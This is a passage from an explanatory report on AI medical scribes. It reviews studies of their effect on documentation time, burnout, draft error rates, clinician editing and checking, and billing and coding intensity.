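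The two percentages differ so much partly because the physicians had done more than half of their typing while the patient was talking. Without that typing, physicians can look at the patient, but the patient still needs time to explain the problem.

The 69% figure also applies only to visits with a scribe. If physicians used one in about 30% of their visits, as with Nabla at UCLA, a 69% saving would average about 20% across all visits, but the saving in the trial was 9.5%. Reading and correcting the drafts probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, because EHR logs normally count work inside the note even when the physician isn't typing.

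Other details of the simulation could have affected the result in either direction. Each visit with a scribe came immediately after one without it, so the physicians may have been getting used to the setup. But none of the scribes connected directly to the record system, which meant extra copying and pasting. The patients were all new and had almost empty charts, whereas many real notes also depend on a long history.

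### More relief than the clock shows

At UCLA, physicians who used DAX reported at least as much relief as those who used Nabla, even though only Nabla measurably reduced the time they spent in notes. Compared with usual care, task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 400. Work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4. The Nabla results for both measures just missed statistical significance, and the two products did about equally well on a broader questionnaire about burnout and working conditions. This suggests that the relief did not come mainly from saved time, since Nabla users would then have reported more of it.

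The UCSF study compared each physician's perceived and logged savings. Of the 252 who answered a survey about three months after starting to use the scribe, 86.5% thought it had reduced their documentation time. Their answers had no statistically significant association with the change in their logged documentation time. The study's model predicts that a physician whose documentation time had not changed would have a 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease, and that even one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour would have only a 43% chance.

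Documentation time did fall on average in that group, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, so most of the physicians were probably right that theirs had fallen, but they were poor judges of how much. Over eight hours the average drop comes to 39 minutes, more than twice the saving in the five-system study, to which UCSF also contributed data. The physicians in the UCSF study had all chosen to use the scribe, and its before-and-after figures have no comparison group.

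A pilot in Hawaii found the same kind of mismatch. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to the logs, while most physicians surveyed said they saved hours per week outside clinic. The gap is harder to explain because the survey also included light users, who would be expected to save less time.

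AI scribes could bring doctors real relief even if they save little time, because the work may take less effort, as it did with Cowan's washing machines. A doctor who writes notes in the evening has to remember what 15 or 20 patients said, and worries during each visit about forgetting something. With a draft waiting, the doctor may spend nearly as long at the computer but no longer has to keep it all in mind. The UCSF researchers think this lighter mental load could itself feel like saved time.

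Other results fit this explanation. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten participants after the trial and heard reports of lower stress and more attention to the patient. The observers in Singapore saw more eye contact. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's announcement that the modest savings in documentation time were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

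Mass General Brigham reports that some users in earlier pilots felt that the AI scribe added to their note-writing time, or was less useful for certain specialties and types of visit.

### How far to trust the burnout figures

The best-known burnout result comes from six American health systems that used Abridge's scribe. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, a drop of about a quarter. They also report 74% lower odds of burnout, which sounds more dramatic than it is. That figure comes from a statistical model of how each individual's odds changed.

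The study had no comparison group, and 30 days is a short time to judge whether someone has recovered from burnout. Only 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to return the second one. The surveys were not anonymous. Abridge distributed them at five of the six health systems, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". The two researchers who ran the statistical analysis received no money from the company, but they could not correct for how it had collected the answers.

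The response rate was even lower in an earlier pilot at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where 11% of the 557 users responded, according to Mass General Brigham. The Hawaii pilot found no significant change in burnout, although physicians there reported less work from writing notes.

The Wisconsin trial is much stronger evidence because participants completed 99.7% of the surveys and the clinicians still waiting for the scribe provided a comparison group. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.62 points. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

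The scribe seems to have made work less draining but not much more rewarding. Professional fulfillment, the trial's other main outcome, rose by only 0.14 points. The p-value of 0.04 would often count as significant, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 because they were testing two main outcomes.

The improvement did not fade noticeably during the trial, which suggests that it was not due only to novelty, at least over a few months. The trial does not show what happens after a year or two, when newer clinicians may never have written notes without a scribe and managers have had time to adjust their expectations.

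The survey results from Wisconsin and UCLA may be biased despite randomization, because the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe. People who expect a tool to help may report that it did, and those still waiting for it may feel worse because they know what they are missing. Clinicians who want to keep the software also have a reason to rate it well. Nearly all of the ten clinicians the Wisconsin team interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took it away.

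A third randomized trial avoids some of this by giving everyone a scribe. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* describes a crossover trial in which 160 clinicians were due to try two products in turn. Burnout was lower than at the start with both products, with no meaningful difference between them. Because the trial had no comparison group working without a scribe, it can't show how much of the improvement the software caused.

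*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of various kinds of medical AI and pooled results for scribes where possible. Work exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points across three studies, and another three suggested that scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout. The two studies of documentation time that met the review's criteria showed no significant reduction. Another review, which Ekstrom cites, included many more scribe studies and found a moderate reduction in documentation workload across 14 of them, but judged their methods generally weak.

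Gong and colleagues also estimated what a new clinic might expect. Their range for work exhaustion runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, and for burnout from almost no risk to nearly four times the original odds. These ranges are very wide because each calculation included only three studies, so they are not evidence that scribes cause burnout in some clinics.

The review rates the evidence that scribes reduce mental workload as moderate-certainty and the evidence on burnout as low-certainty. These ratings seem about right, because surveys with different designs found a lighter mental load and observers have seen signs of it in the consulting room, while the burnout figures depend more on volunteers and short follow-up. Enthusiasm for a new tool would be less likely to skew data on resignations, sick leave and total hours worked.

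Most of these surveys cover the effort of writing notes, which is the task the scribe takes over. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of the effort of checking AI output.

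## How much checking does an AI draft need, and does it get done?

An AI draft needs a full reading while the clinician still remembers the visit. In a 2024 pilot in California, about one draft in 20 contained an error that doctors thought could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. Clinicians edit most drafts, but the share left unedited ranged from 15% to 42% across studies. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed most of the errors that researchers had planted. The time an AI scribe saves therefore depends partly on how carefully clinicians read its drafts.

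### What the doctor has to do

To verify a draft, the doctor compares it with the chart and their memory of the visit, corrects false statements and adds what was left out. The assessment and plan often also need rewriting.

False statements are easiest to catch when they are absurd. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe using the scribe built into Epic's record system in Amsterdam. It transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. A more worrying draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described their cancer history to the cardiologist. That line looks normal in a medical note, so a doctor skimming the draft could easily miss it.

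*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) explains why omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A doctor reading the draft can recognize a wrong dose but has to recall a missing symptom unprompted. This is harder if the doctor has seen several other patients before opening the draft.

The next person to read the note has no memory of the visit to check it against. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, tested two products with 16 specialists at a Veterans Health Administration simulation center in February 2025. One cardiologist had asked a simulated patient about every kind of illicit drug, but the draft didn't mention it. The cardiologist pointed out that people sometimes assume the doctor didn't ask about something if it isn't in the note.

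Another draft in the same test listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. This combination of a missed question and a recorded answer may be the most dangerous, because a doctor who scans the draft for empty sections won't see that allergies still need to be checked.

### How often drafts are wrong

The most useful error rates come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study of 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried an unnamed AI scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 AI drafts of their own notes and rated how much harm each error could cause if it stayed in the note. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real information from the conversation that the software had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%.

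Most of these errors were fairly minor, such as reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram or listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error in the top two levels of severity. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another incorrectly listed the patient as having diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. At that rate, a doctor with 20 drafts a day would get about one with a potentially serious error.

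Omissions were more common than inventions but less often serious. The physicians gave one of the top two ratings to 7 of the 64 omissions and 9 of the 41 inventions. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites other research with a similar pattern. In that research, 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes contained invented content, and the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

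The Davis figure for omissions is probably too low. Physicians assessed the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could count only the omissions they noticed. Biro's study compared drafts with a written script. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read out 11 conversations, based on real visits, to two commercial products. The resulting 44 drafts contained 127 errors, 88 of them omissions. Only 13 drafts (about 30%) had no errors, compared with about two-thirds in Davis, though Biro's team also counted harmless irrelevant text as an error.

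| Study | Products | Omissions | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | One, mid-2024 | In 18% of 356 drafts | Invented content in 11.5%, misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3% |
| Biro | Two, before August 2024 | 88 in 44 drafts | 39 in 44 drafts |

Rates like these don't transfer well from one product to another. *Beyond human ears* points out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others also count omissions and inconsistencies. The products also differ. O´Kane and colleagues cite research in which several scribes recorded the same visit and only 35.8% of the statements in their notes were consistent. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products for primary care, found omissions in all six.

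Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so current scribes may well make fewer errors. Better input could also help. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, about 2%, and only 10 of those were omissions. The other 36 were false entries, including a prawn allergy that the software recorded as no known allergies. The task was much narrower than writing a whole note, but the result suggests that a product can reduce omissions and still leave false statements for the doctor to find.

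Users notice invented content too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they happened frequently. Examples included blood pressures, drug allergies and smoking status that nobody had discussed. These are routine entries in a medical note, so they don't look out of place.

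### What clinicians change

A group at the University of California, Irvine, has studied edits most closely. It had earlier found that clinicians edited most AI drafts before signing them, edited the assessment and plan most heavily, and made the notes slightly shorter overall. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the group examined 713 edits in 200 notes written with two products between September 2024 and August 2025.

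Most of the edits concerned medical content. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40%, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, and some edits fell into more than one category. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID", a nonsensical dose of an epilepsy drug, to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug rash after a blood test came back negative.

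Clinicians also edited drafts to express more uncertainty. They changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease. These edits matter because a later doctor who reads a suspicion as an established diagnosis may stop looking for other causes.

The researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell which edits corrected the software and which reflected a clinician's preferences or second thoughts. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which they asked 30 users of Abridge's scribe about this. Some errors arose because other people were in the room. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which a nurse had come in to discuss.

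Only 17 of the 30 clinicians talked about editing for accuracy, while 25 mentioned billing, legal risk or matching the wording to the evidence, and 26 wanted the note to look professional or be quicker to read. One pointed out that a doctor asks a patient about "black stool" but writes "melena" in the note. Several said the drafts were too long. A neurosurgeon added to the draft the number of weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers want to see that before they approve an operation.

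How much a doctor edits an AI draft is a poor measure of how many errors it contained or how carefully the doctor checked it. A doctor can rewrite half of an accurate draft to suit their own style, or tidy the wording throughout and miss a wrong dose.

Some clinicians try to reduce editing by changing what they say during the visit. One clinician in Irvine summarized the whole visit aloud at the end, and another went through the plan problem by problem. This gives the software better material and lets the patient hear the plan again, but it takes time during the appointment that a log of editing time would not include.

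### Reading time against typing time

The clearest measure of how much doctors edit AI drafts comes from an emergency department in Melbourne. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) collected the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for 248 patients in June and July 2025. The drafts contained 44,589 words in total. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274.

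The team didn't time the doctors. It estimated how long the work would take at typical speeds for the general population.

| Task | Assumed speed | Time for 248 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software produces the drafts | 10 seconds each | 0.7 hours |
| Doctors read 44,589 words | 238 words a minute | 3.1 hours |
| Doctors add or delete 20,414 words | 52 words a minute | 6.5 hours |
| **Total with the scribe** | | **10.3 hours** |
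| Doctors type the final notes, 54,140 words | 52 words a minute | 17.4 hours |

The estimated saving is 7.1 hours, or about 1.7 minutes per note, and it falls to 4.9 hours for fast typists. Editing takes twice as long as reading in this model, so a scribe that omitted less would save much more time than one that only wrote shorter drafts.

The model assumes that doctors read each draft once, at the speed they would read ordinary prose, and need no extra time to compare it with their memory or the chart. If they read everything twice, the time saved drops to about four hours. If they read at 73 words a minute, less than a third of the assumed speed, no time is saved.

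It also assumes that doctors without the scribe would have typed notes just as long. The final notes averaged 218 words. A doctor who would otherwise have typed fewer than about 130 words would have finished sooner without the scribe. But people compose text more slowly than they type it, so the real saving could be larger than the estimate.

The word counts don't quite add up either. Adding 18,140 words to the drafts and removing 2,274 should leave 60,455 words, about 6,300 more than the final notes contained. Akhlaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their automated comparison may have introduced minor inaccuracies. Given this gap, it may have overcounted the additions. Some members of the team were also from the company that made the scribe.

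Still, the study gives unusually direct evidence about omissions. The doctors made 872 separate additions, and the transcript already contained the information for 722 of them, or 83%. In the section for the doctor's impression of what was wrong, the figure was 95%. The software had mostly picked up the information but left it out of the draft, so speaking more clearly or adding microphones would not have solved that problem.

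Simulations suggest that editing an AI draft can take considerably longer than it does in the Melbourne model, which allows about two minutes and 20 seconds per note for reading and editing together. O'Kane and colleagues, citing two simulation studies, report that clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. One of those studies is *The value of simulation testing for the evaluation of ambient digital scribes* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians using Epic in spring 2023, generally without an AI scribe, spent an average of 4.8 minutes writing a whole note. Editing for 4.5 minutes would use up nearly all the time saved on such a note, but a specialist who normally spends ten minutes on a note would still save a lot of time.

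Editing seems to be quicker in everyday practice. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a study of a European health system, found a median editing time of 93 seconds and a mean of 226. The mean is higher because a minority of notes took a very long time to edit. Clinicians got no faster with practice, as the median was 84 seconds in their first two months and 84.5 seconds afterward.

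The difference between simulated and everyday editing has at least two possible explanations. People in a simulation know that researchers are interested in the draft, so they may check it more thoroughly than usual. They are also less familiar with the software and the patient, which makes checking slower.

### Do clinicians read the drafts?

The 93-second median excludes the notes with no recorded edits, which made up about 42% of notes in the European study. Counting them as zeros cuts the median to roughly 20 seconds. If that time also included reading, it would be enough to read about 80 words.

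Other studies found fewer unedited drafts. In Davis, 14.9% of the 960 drafts with usable data had no changes, and the median draft had 9% of its words changed. In the Hawaii pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 drafts needed no editing and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

Clinicians may have read a draft even if they didn't edit it. The Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so even a careful reader would leave many drafts unchanged. In the European study, some clinicians may also have corrected the draft after copying it into the medical record. Clinicians in that study left almost the same share of notes unedited in their first two months as they did later, so there is no sign that they became more complacent.

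The differences between doctors are more suspicious, because the average share of words that a Davis physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty could explain much of this, as could taste. Ear, nose and throat doctors, for example, edited far more than family doctors. But all of these physicians used the same product, so it seems unlikely that those who edited least did so only because they received much better drafts.

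Researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. O'Kane and colleagues argue that the risk grows as drafts become more fluent, because a polished note with a serious mistake may get less scrutiny than a rough one. Meijer and de Jong, as specialists, were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. They found this unsafe with AI drafts because the mistakes were not ones they expected from a person, and they now recommend reading every line.

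Ekstrom calls the effect of automation bias on notes an open empirical question, since most of the research concerns software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Counting edits can't settle the question, because researchers would need to know which errors were in the draft before it was edited. The simplest way to know is to insert the errors deliberately.

### Planted errors in patient messages

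In 2023, health systems began testing another kind of AI draft, replies to patients' portal messages. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that physicians with access to these drafts spent about 22% more time reading and sent replies that were about 18% longer, but did not reply faster. They had the draft to read as well as the patient's message.

A Stanford pilot by Garcia and colleagues in the same year found no change in reading or writing time. Clinicians used only about a fifth of the drafts, yet they reported less burden and exhaustion. Scribes also brought relief without a measured time saving.

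In a 2025 simulation, a team led by Joshua Biro tested whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts. The team asked 20 primary care physicians to answer patients' messages with the help of drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

This simulation is the best evidence that people approve faulty drafts, but doctors may not approve faulty notes at the same rate. The physicians in the simulation had never met the patients, whereas a doctor checking a note took part in the conversation and should find false statements easier to spot. That advantage is smaller for omissions, and it fades during the day. Researchers could run a similar experiment with notes, planting both kinds of error and varying how long doctors wait before checking.

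### When signed notes lost their diagnoses

Clinicians can miss problems in the AI drafts they sign, as a pilot at the University of Wisconsin shows. A small group of clinicians there tried Abridge's scribe in the summer of 2024, before the randomized trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after they started using it. Professional coders judged accuracy as the share of the clinician's codes that the note supported.

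The main cause was a change in the note template, not the language model. The hospital's old template automatically displayed the diagnoses the clinician had entered for the visit, which reminded the clinician to write about each one. The template for AI notes did not display them, so a clinician could enter a correct diagnosis elsewhere in the record and sign a note that omitted it or described it less specifically.

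A clinician had signed each of those notes, but the coders found the pattern in their audit. That fits the difficulty of noticing omissions, since the clinician already knew the diagnosis that was missing from the note. Within about a month, the hospital introduced a new template that included the visit diagnoses again. It also trained the users, and accuracy then returned to its earlier level.

Coders spent almost 600 hours on the audit's manual review during the pilot. The team considered this unsustainable for the larger trial, so it built a language model to review the notes first and pick out ones for the coders to examine. The model's results had a 0.97 correlation with the coders'. Without such an audit, a hospital might not have discovered the problem until an insurer found it.

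### Minutes or errors

Checking an AI draft fully can use up the time it saves, but lighter checking lets more errors through. In the Hawaii pilot, frequent users' notes averaged 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words, which would take more than four minutes to read at the speed used in the Melbourne model. With the scribe, these users spent a total of 5.6 minutes per appointment on notes, down from 7.1, so reading each note in full would take up most of that time.

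They could have read every word in that time, but they would have had less than a minute and a half left for corrections. If they actually read half of each note, reading the other half would take about two minutes, more than the 1.5 minutes they saved. Doctors can safely skip some text, such as familiar template wording, so careful reading would probably add less time than that.

A doctor with 20 drafts a day and the Davis error rate would receive about one potentially serious error a day. If the doctor caught 90% of them, one would reach a signed note about every nine working days. If the doctor missed two-thirds, like the physicians in the message experiment, about two would get through every three days. Most of these would probably never hurt anyone, because the next doctor might ask again or the patient might object. But a false diagnosis can stay in a record for years, especially when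 doctors copy it from note to note.

Clinicians disagree about whether an AI draft is worth the work of checking it. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some considered the reviewing and editing insignificant, while others gave it as a reason not to use the scribe. The British GP Phil Whitaker makes the same objection in *Doctors, beware the AI scribe* (2025), saying that editing the notes takes more time than the scribe saves by writing them.

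Careful review works when somebody has time for it. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of dictated documents in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But that review involved professional transcriptionists, whose whole job was to find mistakes, while a doctor usually has another patient waiting. Meijer and de Jong say that waiting for the draft and checking it somewhat lengthened the gap between their patients.

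A sensible compromise is to check most carefully the parts of a draft where an error would do the most harm. Guo and colleagues recommend a fixed routine that starts with drug names and doses, tests and procedures, the patient's identity, and how certain the note makes a diagnosis sound. A list can also help with omissions, because with prompts such as "allergies?" or "weight loss?" the clinician doesn't have to remember unaided what might be missing. The Irvine group didn't test whether such a routine catches more errors or how long it takes, and the routine would still miss omissions of anything the list doesn't cover.

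### Doctors' own notes

Supporters of scribes can fairly reply that doctors' own notes contain errors too. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which nurses left 50.5% of the patient problems they discussed out of the written record. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omissions as common in existing intensive care documentation. A draft with some gaps could still be better than what a tired doctor writes late in the evening.

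Direct comparisons of AI and human notes differ on which are better. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from four Australian AI scribes with notes by family doctors in four simulated consultations. Three raters scored the human notes somewhat lower overall, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to *AI scribes outperform human scribe in RACGP study* (The Medical Republic, 2025). Both the AI and human notes contained statements that the consultation didn't support.

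A larger American study found the opposite. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* describes how 30 raters scored notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 people for five standardized cases. The raters didn't know who or what had written each note, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. But the people didn't write under the time pressure of a real clinic, so their scores are better evidence of what clinicians can do than of what they usually do.

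Neither study tested what hospitals actually use, which is an AI draft corrected by a person. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, a Dutch study, tested this with medical students, who summarized conversations by hand or edited summaries by a scribe called Autoscriber. Edited summaries took less time and were about as good as handwritten ones, while unedited summaries differed more from the handwritten ones. The students had no time limit when writing by hand, so they may have written better summaries than a busy doctor would. The result supports using the scribe only when a person edits its summaries.

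Even if AI drafts and clinicians' notes had comparable error rates, the errors in AI drafts could be harder to find. In research cited by O'Kane and colleagues, AI summaries omitted less than clinicians' summaries but contained more invented and extraneous detail. Colleagues know that a brief handwritten note leaves things out, but an AI note with a full set of headings and complete sentences gives them less warning that something is wrong. They may trust a false "no known allergies" in it more than they would trust a blank.

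### Links back to the recording

Some scribes let the clinician select a sentence in the draft and see or hear the part of the conversation it came from. Checking a doubtful statement this way is much easier than relying on memory, asking the patient again or searching a 15-minute recording. If a draft lists methadone as a current medication, the doctor can find out in seconds whether anyone said the patient takes it.

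The links are far less useful for omissions, because there is no sentence to select. They also help only if the doctor already doubts the statement, and the physicians who sent flawed messages unedited evidently didn't. It's reasonable to guess that the links save time, but none of the editing studies above timed clinicians with and without them.

Giving the software access to the chart could remove some checking. Epic's scribe can match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's actual prescription, such as furosemide 20 mg once a day, though Meijer and de Jong still found its handling of medication inconsistent. To catch omissions, the software would have to search the transcript for important statements missing from the draft. O´Kane and colleagues list automatic flagging of likely omissions as a possible future development. The Melbourne results suggest this could help a lot, since most of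 what doctors added was already in the transcript.

A link to the recording stops working once the recording is deleted. The Amsterdam hospital's system deletes the audio after a week, and Abridge kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days in the Hawaii pilot. Quick deletion protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who finds a puzzling sentence at the next appointment three months later will have only the note.

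## Do AI scribes lead to longer notes and larger bills?

AI scribes probably raise bills somewhat, but it isn't clear that they make notes longer. In the best billing study, physicians with a scribe billed about 6% more per week than they otherwise would have, and roughly half of the increase came from seeing more patients. Insurers have published much larger national estimates, but these rest mainly on timing and don't separate scribes from other billing software. Studies disagree on whether notes get longer or shorter.

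### Longer in one study, shorter in another

A clinician can spend less time on a note and still produce a longer one, because adding text takes little effort when software supplies it. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a quality improvement study in which AI scribe use was associated with longer notes and a modest fall in median documentation time. Epic's data showed the same pattern between 2020 and 2023, before most clinicians had an AI scribe.

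In Stanford's emergency department, however, Preiksaitis and colleagues found that notes were 690 characters shorter when doctors used the scribe (95% confidence interval 273 to 1,107). That is about 115 words, or 6% of the average note written without the scribe.

Some of this difference may exist because the doctors tended to use the scribe for simpler cases. Adjusting for the patient differences that the team could measure removed more than half of the initial gap of 1,645 characters. Each additional diagnosis was associated with about 1,300 more characters, so the remaining gap would disappear if the scribed visits were simpler by the equivalent of half a diagnosis in ways the data didn't capture. The team checked whether such hidden differences could affect its results for time spent in the record, but not for note length.

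Whether notes get longer also depends on what doctors would have written otherwise. Stanford's notes without a scribe averaged about 11,000 characters, or roughly 1,800 words, so an AI-drafted narrative could easily be shorter than the text it replaced. For an English GP who normally writes a line or two, almost any AI draft would be longer. Product settings matter too, because whoever writes the model's instructions can ask for a sentence or a paragraph.

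Shorter notes aren't always better. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* points out that the Stanford notes may have been shorter because they left out something relevant. The doctors in Melbourne had to add back a lot of information that their scribe had picked up but omitted.

When notes get longer, readers can lose more time than the writer saves. Suppose a scribe saves the writer one minute and adds 150 words. At the reading speed in the Melbourne model, each person who reads the whole note spends 38 seconds on the extra text, so two readers together lose more than the minute saved. Readers may include the next doctor, a nurse, a billing specialist or the patient. They can skim, but then they may miss something important.

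The writer's activity log doesn't record the extra time colleagues spend reading longer notes. Even a difference-in-differences study might not detect it, because colleagues without a scribe read those notes too, so reading time would rise in both groups.

### How one more line raises the price

Under the 2021 rules, when clinicians don't bill an office visit by time, its billing level depends on the problems they dealt with, the information they reviewed and the risk of the treatment. One line about a second illness can therefore affect the level more than a page of family history.

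Suppose a patient comes in about controlled high blood pressure. The doctor renews the prescription, then asks about the patient's stable diabetes and decides to keep the metformin dose unchanged. A doctor in a hurry might write up only the blood pressure, and one stable chronic illness supports a level 3 visit (code 99213).

An AI scribe drafts from the whole conversation, so its note would probably include both conditions. Two stable chronic illnesses and a decision about a prescription drug support billing the visit at level 4 (code 99214). At Medicare's 2026 prices, the clinic receives $40.42 more. The doctor gave this care but would otherwise not have recorded it, so the higher bill is correct.

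Now suppose another doctor manages the diabetes and the patient only mentions it in passing. The draft might still contain "diabetes, stable, continue metformin". If the doctor signs it and bills level 4, the visit looks more complex than it was. This can happen without any intent to defraud, because the doctor may simply miss a plausible line in the draft. The note then looks the same as one from a visit where the doctor did manage the diabetes.

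Insurers usually pay for an inpatient hospital stay by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category with its own price. Many DRGs have more than one price tier, and a single secondary diagnosis, such as anemia, can move a stay into a higher tier.

Extra diagnoses also count in risk adjustment, which pays insurers more for sicker members. The main example is Medicare Advantage, in which Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, multiplied by a risk score based on recorded diagnoses. Suppose the basic payment is $1,000 a month. If a newly recorded illness raises a member's score from 1.0 to 1.2, the insurer receives $1,200. An insurer can therefore gain from fuller notes in Medicare Advantage and lose from them in its other plans, where it pays doctors per visit. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief* that doctors receive some of the extra Medicare Advantage money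 only if their contract with the insurer shares it.

Dai and colleagues think under-documentation is common, because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions or understate how hard a decision was. They cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the average number of diagnoses documented per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 when doctors used a scribe. We can't tell from this increase how many of the added diagnoses the doctors had actually dealt with.

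More text doesn't always lead to more diagnoses. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared annual visit notes in the Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's system written with an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. The AI-drafted notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but the patients received less diagnosis and treatment for them, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*. The researchers wrote that "increased documentation did not translate to increased attention to depressive symptoms".

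They suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, as autopilot reduced pilots' proficiency. A less worrying explanation is that the scribe records mild symptoms that clinicians would not have written down or treated, which would make treatment look rarer relative to the symptoms on record. Because the study was retrospective, it can't show which explanation is right.

Comparing the recording of a visit with the signed note and the bill is a direct way to separate unrecorded care from apparent complexity. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind. Auditors would have to work quickly, because some hospitals and vendors delete recordings within days or weeks.

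### Who has measured the bills

Coding intensity, the average severity or complexity recorded in billing codes for a given set of patients, was rising in the US long before AI scribes. Insurers and hospitals now disagree about whether AI has sped up the rise.

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital admissions for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company, in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers office visits at six health systems. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed individual physicians at UCSF in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. Providence (2026), a health system based in Washington state, studied its own clinicians.

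| Analysis | Who did it | What it compares | Can it attribute the change to scribes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wennberg and colleagues | A company that Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers own | Hospitals with fast and slow growth in complex cases | No, it doesn't sort hospitals by their use of AI |
| Trilliant Health | A data company that sells mainly to hospitals | Six systems with their own past | No |
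| Holmgren and colleagues | UCSF researchers | Physicians with and without a scribe, before and after | To a fair extent, though physicians chose whether to adopt |
| Providence | The health system's own researchers | Clinicians with their own past | Only weakly |

### The insurers' $2.3 billion

Blue Health Intelligence belongs to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) and some of its member insurers (BenefitsPRO, 2026). Its analysts studied admissions between April 2022 and March 2025 for patients with commercial insurance from participating plans, which have about 62 million members. They included only DRGs with several price tiers and counted an admission as complex if the hospital billed a tier for patients with complications or additional illnesses.

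In the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase, the share of complex admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the analysts chose the first group for its fast growth. Those hospitals also started lower, so part of their increase may have been catching up, although they ended above the rest.

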